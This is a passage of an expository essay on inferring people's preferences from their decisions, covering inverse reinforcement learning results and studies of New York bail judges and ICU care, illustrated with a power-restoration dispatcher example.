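The dispatcher's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that explain any policy equally well but from which the analyst learns nothing. They assume that a policy always makes the same decision in the same situation, so the table applies the pairs to a dispatcher who always starts in A.

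| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and goes to A out of habit |
| Takes the decision with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants exactly what happens and never errs |
| Takes the decision with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants the opposite and always errs |

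The last pair is an extreme case of a general pattern. If a sensible pair explains the decisions, so does the pair in which the dispatcher has the opposite reward and is just as good at minimizing it. A dispatcher who wanted to favor district B but got every decision backwards would leave the same log as the loyalist.

Opposite motives can also lead to the same decision in less absurd cases. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house that only one possible holding could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

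Watching Alice play more hands would help in practice, but only because people already assume she is fairly sensible. The theorem already assumes the analyst knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The smart meters and reversed reports that separated the three dispatchers therefore do not avoid its conclusion. Those tests show where each dispatcher would send the crew in new conditions, which reveals what the dispatcher values only if dispatchers generally do what serves their values.

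Acting on a guess about the reward can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, some reward would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible. With two districts, a coin toss meets this limit exactly, because it loses on average half the difference in reward between them. Any other policy could lose more.

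### Why simpler explanations are not better ones

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would eliminate the friend of B who gets everything backwards. They measured the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

In any pair that explains a policy, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of the three uninformative pairs needs only that program and a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does". They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity favours them. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation lengthens it by only two minus signs.

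These results require a programming language in which such instructions are short. This is a mild condition, though someone could design a language that violates it. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that include running time, and found that similar tricks still work.

They only conjecture that the explanation a reasonable person would give is more complex than the uninformative ones. They argue that a full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each bias is. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for something, and it seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include that difference and many others like it. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity does not depend on it. If simplicity cannot even distinguish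 a dispatcher who wants the power on from one who wants it off, it will not settle whether the dispatcher favours A.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, because they constantly judge each other's motives and often agree.

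Some normative assumptions are so weak that hardly anyone would object to them, such as that dispatchers do not want outages to last longer. This assumption rules out the reversed explanations but leaves the loyalist, the egalitarian and the rule-follower, who all want power restored and disagree only about where to begin. To tell them apart, the analyst has to assume something about what dispatchers believe and how they make mistakes. Stronger assumptions can distinguish more explanations but are more likely to be wrong.

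### Slightly wrong models of the demonstrator

Noisy rationality is a strong assumption, and nobody thinks it is exactly true. Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct model of the dispatcher need not lead to a nearly correct reward, so the assumption may not be useful even as an approximation.

The distance between two rewards ranges from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. If the analyst's discount factor γ differs even slightly from the dispatcher's, or if the analyst is slightly wrong about where actions lead, no method based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

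The depot example shows how this happens with discounting. At γ = 0.95, the change of −100 counts as −95 and cancels the +95. At γ = 0.90, it counts as only −90, so going by the depot looks 5 units better. Multiplying both changes by 100 would make it look 500 units better without changing the dispatcher's behaviour at γ = 0.95. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large, even if the two values of γ are almost equal.

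Skalse and Abate illustrate errors about where actions lead with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for moving straight right and gains 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to move right earns (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 point on average, so the robot keeps doing it. An analyst who thinks the grid is dry and the robot never slips will conclude that it likes moving right, but on a dry grid this robot would go left.

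Analysts of dispatch logs could make a similar mistake if they assumed that crews always reach the district they set out for. A dispatcher might send a crew towards district A because the road there often floods and the detour passes a damaged substation. The dispatcher would appear from the log to prefer district A, but would actually want the substation repaired.

Small errors in the recorded policy can also reverse the inferred ranking. If crews started in A in 51 of 100 cases, the noisy-rational formula would give A an advantage of 0.04. With 49 starts in A, it would give B the same advantage. These two rewards rank the districts in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though the logs differ by only two decisions. Skalse and Abate show that every model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness.

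These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if nobody would ever have either of them. In the 51–49 case, the dispatcher is almost indifferent, so the wrong choice is almost as good for them as the right one. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards under consideration might rule out the worst errors, but the true reward has to stay within the limits, and deciding what limits are reasonable requires another normative assumption.

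### Errors that mislead and errors that inform

This danger can arise in practice. Suppose that the repair in A takes one day and restores power to 400 customers, while the repair in B takes two days and restores it to 900. Starting in A leads to 400 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 3,100 customer-days without power, and starting in B leads to 900 × 2 + 400 × 3 = 3,000. A dispatcher who wanted to minimize the total and planned far enough ahead would start in B, but one who considered only the first day would start in A, because nobody in B would get power back that day.

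An analyst who assumed that this short-sighted dispatcher had planned the whole restoration would explain the choice by inferring that the dispatcher valued a customer in A at least 1.125 times as much as a customer in B. The analyst would mistake a short planning horizon for favouritism, and a system trained on the inferred reward would then be optimised to favour A.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied errors like this in simulations. They built artificial demonstrators with eight types of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and then tried to infer the rewards behind their behaviour. When they assumed noisy rationality instead of the true bias, the inferred rewards could be less accurate than their initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias gave much better results, even if they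 misjudged its strength.

Chan and colleagues also found that irrational people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, provided the analyst models the irrationality correctly. In the two-district example, a perfectly rational dispatcher would start in A every time, whether they preferred it slightly or strongly. A noisily rational dispatcher would show how strong the preference is by how often they mistakenly started in the other district. At β = 1, a dispatcher with a preference of 0.4 starts in A about 60% of the time, and one with a preference of 2.2 does so 90% of the time. The paper proves that, in cases with one situation and two decisions, noisy behaviour can reveal the reward completely while rational behaviour reveals nothing.

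Researchers simulated drivers merging between two cars and tried to infer which of four rewards each driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour gave almost no information about their reward. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake when their reward put enough weight on speed, and this gave some evidence of which reward they had.

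This is encouraging, but it depends on knowing how people err, including whether their mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Chan and colleagues knew each demonstrator's bias because all the demonstrators were simulated, but a utility would not know the biases of the people whose decisions it logged.

### Learning how people err

Another option is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on small simulated mazes where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the researchers knew the demonstrator's reward in some mazes and could study the errors there. In the other, they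 knew none of the rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning and then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour. To score each method, they planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. Of the 12 kinds of demonstrator, six chose consistently, five of them with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The averages below come from the results in the paper's appendix.

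| Method | Consistent demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network, planner learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, planner learned by assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, assuming perfect rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Exact calculation, assuming rationality | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning demonstrators' biases helps, but that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit. This is true for the consistent demonstrators. An exact calculation that wrongly assumed they were rational did better than a network that learned their biases, probably because most of them still eventually reached the best square. For noisy demonstrators, the network did better, and the exact calculation earned as little as 9%. The best method therefore depends on what kind of errors people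 make, which the analyst is trying to find out.

The second method depended on the assumption of near-optimality. Shah and colleagues built it in by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner. When they skipped this step, the inferred rewards earned between −4% and 3% of the maximum on average, even though the network still predicted the demonstrators' actions, in most cases better than before. Accurately predicting the dispatchers' decisions is therefore not evidence that a system has correctly inferred what they want.

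A utility could adapt the first method by running drills in which it tells dispatchers exactly what to minimize. Their errors might reveal how they plan, which could help an analyst interpret the real logs. This would work only if dispatchers planned the same way during a hurricane. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that people plan the same way even across different everyday tasks. A loyalist could also follow instructions perfectly in a drill and go back to favouring A afterwards.

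### Rewards that several dispatchers nearly maximize

The analyst may need to know only how badly people err, not in what way. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, meaning the difference between the reward the person earns and the most that anyone could earn. They then keep every reward function compatible with all the limits.

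Let d be the share of the time that a policy spends on each decision in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is then r · d, the sum of each reward multiplied by its share. To make shortfalls comparable, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. If demonstrator k has shares dₖ and a declared limit εₖ, the set of possible rewards is

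{ r : max r · d − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k }

where the maximum covers all possible policies. This is a set of linear constraints, so a computer can search it efficiently. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow.

In the two-district example, let D = r(A) − r(B) be the advantage of starting in A, which can range from −1 to 1. If D is positive, the best policy always starts in A, and a dispatcher who does so 90% of the time has a shortfall of 0.1 × D. If D is negative, the best policy always starts in B, and the shortfall is 0.9 × |D|.

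| Declared limit ε | Possible values of D |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only |
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 to 1 |
| 0.45 | −0.5 to 1 |

A limit of 0.1 rules out a substantial advantage for B but still allows D to be zero. Suppose a second dispatcher has the same limit but starts in A only 40% of the time. That dispatcher's decisions allow D to be between −0.25 and 0.17. Only values between −0.11 and 0.17 are consistent with both dispatchers' decisions, so their disagreement shows that neither district can have a large advantage.

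Kim and colleagues give two guarantees about how close the remaining rewards come to the right ones. They measure the gap by taking the truly optimal policy and finding its largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. The first guarantee is

gap ≤ min ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε )

d* describes the optimal policy, and the minimum is over all mixtures of the demonstrators, with their limits mixed in the same proportions. The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences between the shares. The gap is therefore small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared limit.

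The second guarantee is that the gap is at most δ if, for every reward that would make the optimal policy fall short by more than δ, some demonstrator can expose that reward as wrong. Under some correct reward, this demonstrator's shortfall must be within δ of the declared limit. Switching to the wrong reward must also benefit the optimal policy more than it benefits the demonstrator. No demonstrator has to be near-optimal, but in practice they have to make different mistakes, and the declared limits have to be nearly exact.

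In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that fits a single reward to everyone's behaviour under an assumption similar to noisy rationality. Demonstrators moved through a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that served as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the standard one. The standard method tends to give high rewards to frequent behaviour, and most demonstrators walked past any given portal.

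A second experiment used arithmetic problems that required five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and gave wrong instructions for the others. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on the demonstrations and checked how often it rated a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

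These are good results from poor demonstrators, and they require a much weaker assumption than noisy rationality. But in both experiments, the demonstrators' mistakes came from gaps in their knowledge, and each demonstrator had a different gap. Dispatchers at one utility may all make the same mistake because they receive the same outage reports and learn from the same colleagues.

The method fails when demonstrators share a mistake and the declared limit is too small. Suppose more people in B depend on medical equipment, and the true value of D is −0.5. A dispatcher who starts in A 90% of the time then has a shortfall of 0.45. If the utility trusts its staff and declares a limit of 0.1, the set runs from −0.11 to 1 and excludes the true value. Adding a colleague who starts in A 80% of the time, with the same limit, narrows the set to between −0.11 and 0.5. The estimate looks more precise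 but is still wrong, and adding more demonstrators cannot bring the true reward back into the set.

Kim and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no declared limit excludes a correct reward. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking the results. If the utility checked the results by using them to predict its dispatchers' later decisions, it would miss a bias that all the dispatchers shared.

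Accurate limits would keep the true reward but would not narrow the range much. With limits of 0.45 and 0.4 for the two dispatchers, D could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The designers would then have to choose one reward from this range. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor policy, such as one that decides at random. Here that reward is D = 1, with all the value on starting in A. The rule makes sense when demonstrators are better than chance, but these two are worse than a coin toss under the true reward.

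The method is therefore most useful when dispatchers disagree. A utility could compare day and night shifts, or staff from different depots, and should be wary of any priority they all appear to share. Crews borrowed from other utilities after a hurricane might help, if they sometimes decided for themselves where to start and did not know the local habits.

### Priorities in ranked order

All these methods look for a single number to maximize, but utilities publish ranked lists of priorities. If a hospital counts as much as 1,000 homes, a repair that reconnects 1,001 homes comes before the hospital. In a strict ranking with hospitals at the top, the hospital comes first no matter how many homes are waiting. Mathematicians call such rankings lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

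Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a way to infer ranked rewards from repeated choices between pairs of options. Their examples come from cancer treatment and organ transplants, but a log of cases in which a free crew could have gone to either of two faults would have the same form. At each rank i, the probability that option x is significantly better than option y is

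Pᵢ(x better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ × (rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − tᵢ)))

This resembles noisy rationality, with αᵢ in place of β, but adds a threshold tᵢ below which people tend to ignore a difference. If neither option is significantly better at one rank, the choice depends on the next rank.

Suppose the first rank gives 1 to a fault that has cut off a hospital and 0 to any other, with α = 10 and t = 0.5. If only one of two faults has cut off a hospital, the crew goes to that fault first at least 99% of the time. If neither has, the first rank produces a tie about 99% of the time, and the decision passes to the second rank, which might be customer-days saved.

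A preference for district A could sit at the third rank. It would have no effect when one repair clearly saved more customer-days than the other, so most logged decisions would be consistent with the utility's published rules. In the two-district example with smart meters, however, the first two ranks tie and the third decides nearly every case. The preference also decides many more cases if dispatchers at the second rank ignore differences of less than 100 customer-days rather than only those below 10.

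Hüyük and colleagues designed their method to learn the rewards, their order and the thresholds together, without a list of the relevant factors in advance. An analyst could therefore find a third rank that separates A from B without first suspecting favouritism. But the method assumes a particular kind of noise in people's choices. Also, a depot in A or a bridge that often closes could produce the same third rank as a dispatcher who prefers A.

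## Telling a priority from a mistake in real decisions

An analyst who has only a log of decisions must make assumptions about how people err before inferring what they want. Records of outcomes can replace some of those assumptions, especially if similar cases reached different decision makers by chance. New York City's bail cases meet both conditions, and economists have used them to separate judges' preferences from their mistaken beliefs.

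A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail before trial. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) describes hearings held soon after arrest that usually last a few minutes. The judge sees the charge, the criminal record and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, and can release the defendant on a promise to return, set cash bail or refuse bail. Researchers usually simplify this to release or detention, and count people who cannot pay their bail as detained. The judge is not supposed to punish anyone at this stage. In the years studied, New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date, so the official objective was unusually narrow.

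Judges rotate through day and night shifts, and a coordinator spreads cases across the open courtrooms, so police officers and lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case. Judges who take turns on the same shift, such as Wednesday nights in one courtroom in one month, should therefore see similar defendants on average. Arnold and colleagues checked whether lenient judges received defendants with different records and found mostly small differences that chance could explain.

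### Outcomes for the released only

Defendants held in jail can't miss a court date, so the log shows whether defendants would appear in court only for those a judge released. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them fail to appear. The judge's record is then consistent with any failure rate for the whole group from 14%, if none of the 30 detained defendants would have failed to appear, to 44%, if all of them would have.

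Judges may also base detention on information that isn't logged. If two defendants have similar records, a judge may detain the one who mentioned in court a plan to leave the state. An algorithm trained on released defendants would wrongly predict that both are equally likely to return to court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the assignment of judges to get around this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a program to predict each defendant's risk and compared its choices with the judges'. Their data come from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a reanalysis of the data, counts 758,027 cases that required a release decision.

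Suppose two judges are assigned similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 of every 100 while the strict one releases 80. An analyst can start with the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose conduct is on record, and remove the ten that the program rates riskiest, as if they had been detained. The analyst can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. This method can't test releasing people the lenient judge detained, because nobody knows how they would have behaved.

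In one of their policy simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

### Aims the program was not scored on

A program that reduces crime more than judges do may not be better at what the judges were trying to do. Some judges may care mainly about violent crime, or may want to avoid widening racial inequality. If the comparison leaves out those aims, a judge who pursues them will look incompetent. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. Similarly, a dispatcher who sends a crew to a street with several home ventilators would look incompetent to anyone who counted only customer-days.

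They checked for it by scoring the program on other aims as well. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence against the most obvious alternative aims, but it does not rule out aims that nobody recorded. A judge who released riskier defendants because they had small children at home would still appear to have misjudged their risk.

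The comparison also pools all the judges. Rambachan (2024) argues in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that the pooled comparison can identify mistakes only if all judges have the same preferences and equally good private information, and if their preferences do not depend on who the defendant is. Real judges probably meet none of these conditions. Rambachan developed a way to examine judges one at a time.

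### Could any priority explain the releases?

Rambachan's test lets an analyst look for mistakes in a judge's decisions without guessing what the judge wants. The analyst checks whether any preference from a broad class, combined with accurate beliefs and any private information, could have produced the decisions. If none could, the judge is making what Rambachan calls a systematic prediction mistake.

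Let p be the probability that a defendant would fail to appear. Let c be the cost, to the judge, of detaining someone who would have appeared, and 1 − c the cost of releasing someone who fails to appear. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can add up to 1. Releasing the defendant costs p × (1 − c) on average and detaining them costs (1 − p) × c, so releasing is better when

p < c

A judge who thinks a missed court date is three times as bad as an unnecessary detention has a threshold of c = 0.25, and releases anyone whose risk p of missing court is below it. Private information, such as a remark in court, can change the judge's estimate of p for a particular defendant, but not the threshold.

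If the judge's beliefs are accurate, everyone released has an estimated risk of at most c, so the failure rate among released defendants cannot exceed c in any group. Everyone detained has an estimated risk of at least c, so the failure rate that detained defendants would have had cannot be below c in any group. The decisions are therefore consistent with some value of c only if

highest failure rate among the released, in any group ≤ lowest possible ceiling on the failure rate among the detained, in any group

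The ceiling comes from the other judges. For example, if lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants who have never missed a court date, and 7 of those released fail to appear, then at most 12 of the 100 would fail if all were released, counting all 5 who were detained. If a stricter judge sees the same kind of defendants and releases 80 of every 100, and 4 fail to appear, then at most 8 of the 20 detained would have failed (12 minus 4), a ceiling of 40%.

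Suppose the same judge also releases some defendants who have missed several court dates, and 45% of them fail to appear. To justify those releases, c must be at least 0.45, but to justify the detentions in the first group, c can be at most 0.40. No value of c satisfies both, whatever the judge learned in court. The judge could have released more of the first group and fewer of the second, which would have reduced missed court dates without jailing more people.

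Rambachan proves that the test needs two kinds of assumption. The first is an informative ceiling on the failure-to-appear rate among detained defendants. Without it, every judge passes, because all the detained defendants might have failed to appear and the judge might have known it. The second is an assumption about which recorded characteristics may affect how heavily the judge weighs each kind of error. A judge who cares about age could have one threshold for the young and another for the old, so the analyst has to compare defendants within the same age group. If the judge may care about every recorded characteristic, each group can have its own threshold and almost any pattern of releases passes. This resembles the general result that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors, but here a fairly modest assumption makes it possible to separate them.

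Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom heard at least 5,000. They predicted defendants' risk from the conduct of people whom other judges had released, and sorted defendants into ten risk levels. They then repeated the test under four assumptions about what else the judges might care about.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's costs | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
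|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 (48%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race | 12 of 25 (48%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 (48%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Race and felony charge | 14 of 25 (56%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The correction allows for the chance that, in 25 separate tests, a judge or two might fail by bad luck. In principle, the test should be easier to pass when it allows judges to care about more things, but the last row is higher, probably because Rambachan and Ludwig formed new risk groups for each version.

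They also addressed omitted payoffs by allowing judges to weigh missed court dates, arrests for non-violent crimes and arrests for violent crimes separately. At least 20% of judges still failed, compared with at least 64% when they treated any missed court date or new arrest as a single outcome.

The judges who failed reacted too little to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Every failing judge's largest violation involved defendants in the lowest two or highest two of the ten risk levels, and all 25 judges passed when the test covered only the middle six levels. Most of the largest violations also involved Black defendants.

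A judge who fails the test may have an unusual priority rather than a mistaken belief. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data do not include. If married defendants were more likely to miss court and the judge was also more reluctant to detain them, the judge could fail despite having accurate beliefs. The cases also date from before 2019, when New York substantially changed its bail law.

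Passing the test doesn't prove that a judge has good judgment or is fair. The test resolves every doubt about what the judge knew in the judge's favor, and three of its four versions allow the judge to care about race. A judge who released white defendants with risks up to 35% but Black defendants only with risks up to 25% could easily pass those versions. That judge would be like the loyalist dispatcher. For judges who pass, however, the two sides of the inequality give a range for c. If the range for white defendants were entirely above the range for Black defendants, the log would show a priority that accurate beliefs could not explain.

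### Clear cases and close ones

Mistakes are most obvious in clear cases, where hardly any trade-off could justify the decision. Priorities are easier to see in doubtful cases. Laidlaw and Russell prove this in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* for inverse decision theory, in which an analyst tries to infer from someone's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty how they weigh the two possible errors.

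Their example is a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c now measure how bad it is to treat someone who is not having one, and 1 − c how bad it is to miss one. The same calculation as for the judge shows that the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats patients at 20% but not at 19% has c = 0.2, which means the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

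If tests were always conclusive, every patient would have a probability of either 0 or 100%. All doctors would then make the same decisions, whatever their value of c, and no number of records would show how they weighed the errors. With uncertain cases, the analyst only has to find where the decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions needed is roughly proportional to

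1 / (density of cases near the threshold × desired precision)

so an analyst with half as many borderline patients needs about twice as many records in total.

In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, inconsistent choices revealed people's preferences, whereas here the doctor can be perfectly consistent and the variety comes from the patients. Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some error. If the doctor ignores one of the test results but otherwise decides as well as possible, an analyst who knows which result the doctor ignores can still recover c. An analyst who doesn't know can also recover c if the best rule does not change too much from one way of ignoring information to another.

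The method assumes that the analyst knows the true probabilities and that the doctor's beliefs match them, apart from this kind of neglect. Suppose the patients a doctor finds to be close cases have a true risk of 10%, but the doctor believes it is 20%. The analyst would conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor's own figure is four. Close cases can measure the doctor's priority precisely only if other evidence, such as a test like Rambachan's, gives some reason to trust the doctor's beliefs.

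### The racial gap in release rates

Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 cases handled by 268 New York judges, who released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing defendants from the same court and period reduces the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining gap could exist because the two groups would have missed court or been arrested again at different rates if released.

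Arnold and colleagues wanted to measure disparate impact, which in American discrimination law covers the unjustified effects of a practice regardless of intent. They define it as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, but the calculation needs only the average for each group. The invented figures below illustrate the calculation for one judge.

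| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 30 | 40 |
| Released, no misconduct | 63 | 51 |
| Released, misconduct | 18 | 22 |
| Release rate overall | 81% | 73% |
| Release rate, those who would behave | 63/70 = 90% | 51/60 = 85% |
| Release rate, those who would not | 18/30 = 60% | 22/40 = 55% |

The overall gap is 8 points, but it is 5 among defendants who would have behaved alike. The other 3 points come from the difference in average risk. Everything in the table is on record except the second row, which can be estimated because defendants are assigned to judges at random. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would match the average for all defendants, because the judge received a random sample of them.

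No judge releases every defendant, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. A straight line gave an average misconduct risk of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants, and curved lines gave similar figures. The method doesn't require a theory of how judges think, but it is accurate only if the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge in the data.

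By their most conservative estimate, disparate impact accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62% of the gap. They estimate that 87% of judges discriminate against Black defendants, and that stricter judges discriminate more.

Many studies would instead have compared defendants with the same charge and criminal record. Doing so here reduces the estimate by 0.7 points, but the smaller estimate is not necessarily better. If judges give too much weight to a kind of prior arrest that is more common among Black defendants, the criminal record is how the harm occurs, and comparing people with the same record would hide it. Surnames played a similar role in the St George's admissions program.

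The 62% measures an effect, so it doesn't show whether judges had a priority. Arnold and colleagues distinguish two causes. In the first, which they call "racial bias", judges apply a stricter standard to Black defendants because of either preference or an inaccurate stereotype. In the second, statistical discrimination, judges predict risk accurately but treat people differently because the groups differ in average risk, or because the available information predicts risk better for one group than the other.

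To separate these explanations, they modelled judges as differing in how much risk they accept for each race and in how well they recognise it. If a judge accepts less risk from Black defendants, the riskiest Black defendants the judge releases will be safer than the riskiest white ones. Differences in average risk or in the quality of information affect the whole pattern of releases and misconduct, not just the borderline cases.

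The model shows both racial bias and statistical discrimination. The higher average risk of Black defendants widens the gap, because judges rely partly on the group average when they cannot tell who will behave. Less precise information about Black defendants narrows it, perhaps because judges release most people and seldom detain someone over a weak warning sign.

This split is useful, but it doesn't separate priorities from mistakes. A judge who dislikes Black defendants and one who sincerely overestimates their risk both count as biased. They correspond to the loyalist and the egalitarian dispatcher, and accurate information would change only the second judge's decisions. The measure also takes defendants' conduct as given. Arnold and colleagues point out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could itself raise the recorded rate of new arrests, so the 2.6 points they leave out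 may include discrimination by people other than the judges.

### When agreement is the standard

Intensive care units produce equally rich logs, but a patient's later health is harder to interpret than a missed court date, because sicker patients may go to different doctors and get different treatment. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) therefore judged treatment by how much it differed from what other clinicians did.

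They used records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, covering 4,488 patients with hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis. A clustering program sorted the patients' vital signs and laboratory results into 200 typical conditions for each illness. The researchers then applied maximum-entropy IRL to infer how much clinicians valued each condition. For every treatment decision, they calculated the expected value of the condition that would follow, r(chosen), and the corresponding value for the best available treatment, r(best). A patient's whole record received the score

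C = exp( average of r(chosen) − r(best) )

A record in which every decision matched the inferred best choice scores 1, and one with an average shortfall of 0.1 scores about 0.90. The main analysis excluded the lowest-scoring half of the records and reran IRL on the rest, on the assumption that a record with a few known poor decisions probably contains others.

The removed records came fairly evenly from different groups of patients, except that Hispanic patients with sepsis were more likely to have records removed. The effects of removal were less even among patients with hypotension. Following the new policy would have increased the inferred reward more for Black patients than for white ones, more for patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) than for those on Medicare (mainly for older people), and more for single patients than for married ones. There were no significant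 differences among patients with sepsis. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest this is because sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for bias.

They conclude that Black patients with hypotension would benefit more from the consensus treatment, and so may be receiving worse care. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The benefit differed by 0.0098 between Black and white patients, on a reward scale from −1 to 1. IRL inferred that reward from the clinicians' own decisions, so the benefit is not a measure of health. Patients whose records the method removed were no more likely to die in hospital than other patients, although death is a crude measure of care.

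More fundamentally, the method cannot detect a priority that all the clinicians share. In the two-district log, noisy-rational IRL gives starting in A a reward 2.2 higher than starting in B, so the 90 starts in A have a shortfall of zero and the ten starts in B each have a shortfall of 2.2. Removing the worst tenth of the records deletes every start in B. In the second round, all the remaining crews go to A, and the inferred preference for A grows as large as the method allows. The same would happen in a hospital where most doctors undertreated one group's pain, because the method would first remove the records of the few doctors who treated it properly.

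Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clear consensus about good treatment, and that a poor first model could remove useful records. They suggest using several starting points and removing records in smaller, repeated rounds. These steps would make the consensus more stable but would not correct it if it was wrong.

The bail studies avoid this problem because they judge decisions by what defendants did afterwards, not by whether other judges agreed. They do need judges to differ in how many people they release, because the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges indicates how similar defendants detained by strict judges might have behaved. This method allowed Arnold and colleagues to find that nearly nine in ten judges shared a fault.

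### Natural experiments in power restoration

A dispatch log is better than a bail judge's records in one respect. Crews eventually repair every fault, so the utility learns how long each repair took, including the delayed ones. But it doesn't learn how long a delayed repair would have taken on the first day, when the road may still have been flooded.

The bigger difference is that nobody assigns crews at random, so researchers would need to find something that changed the order of repairs for reasons unrelated to the damage.

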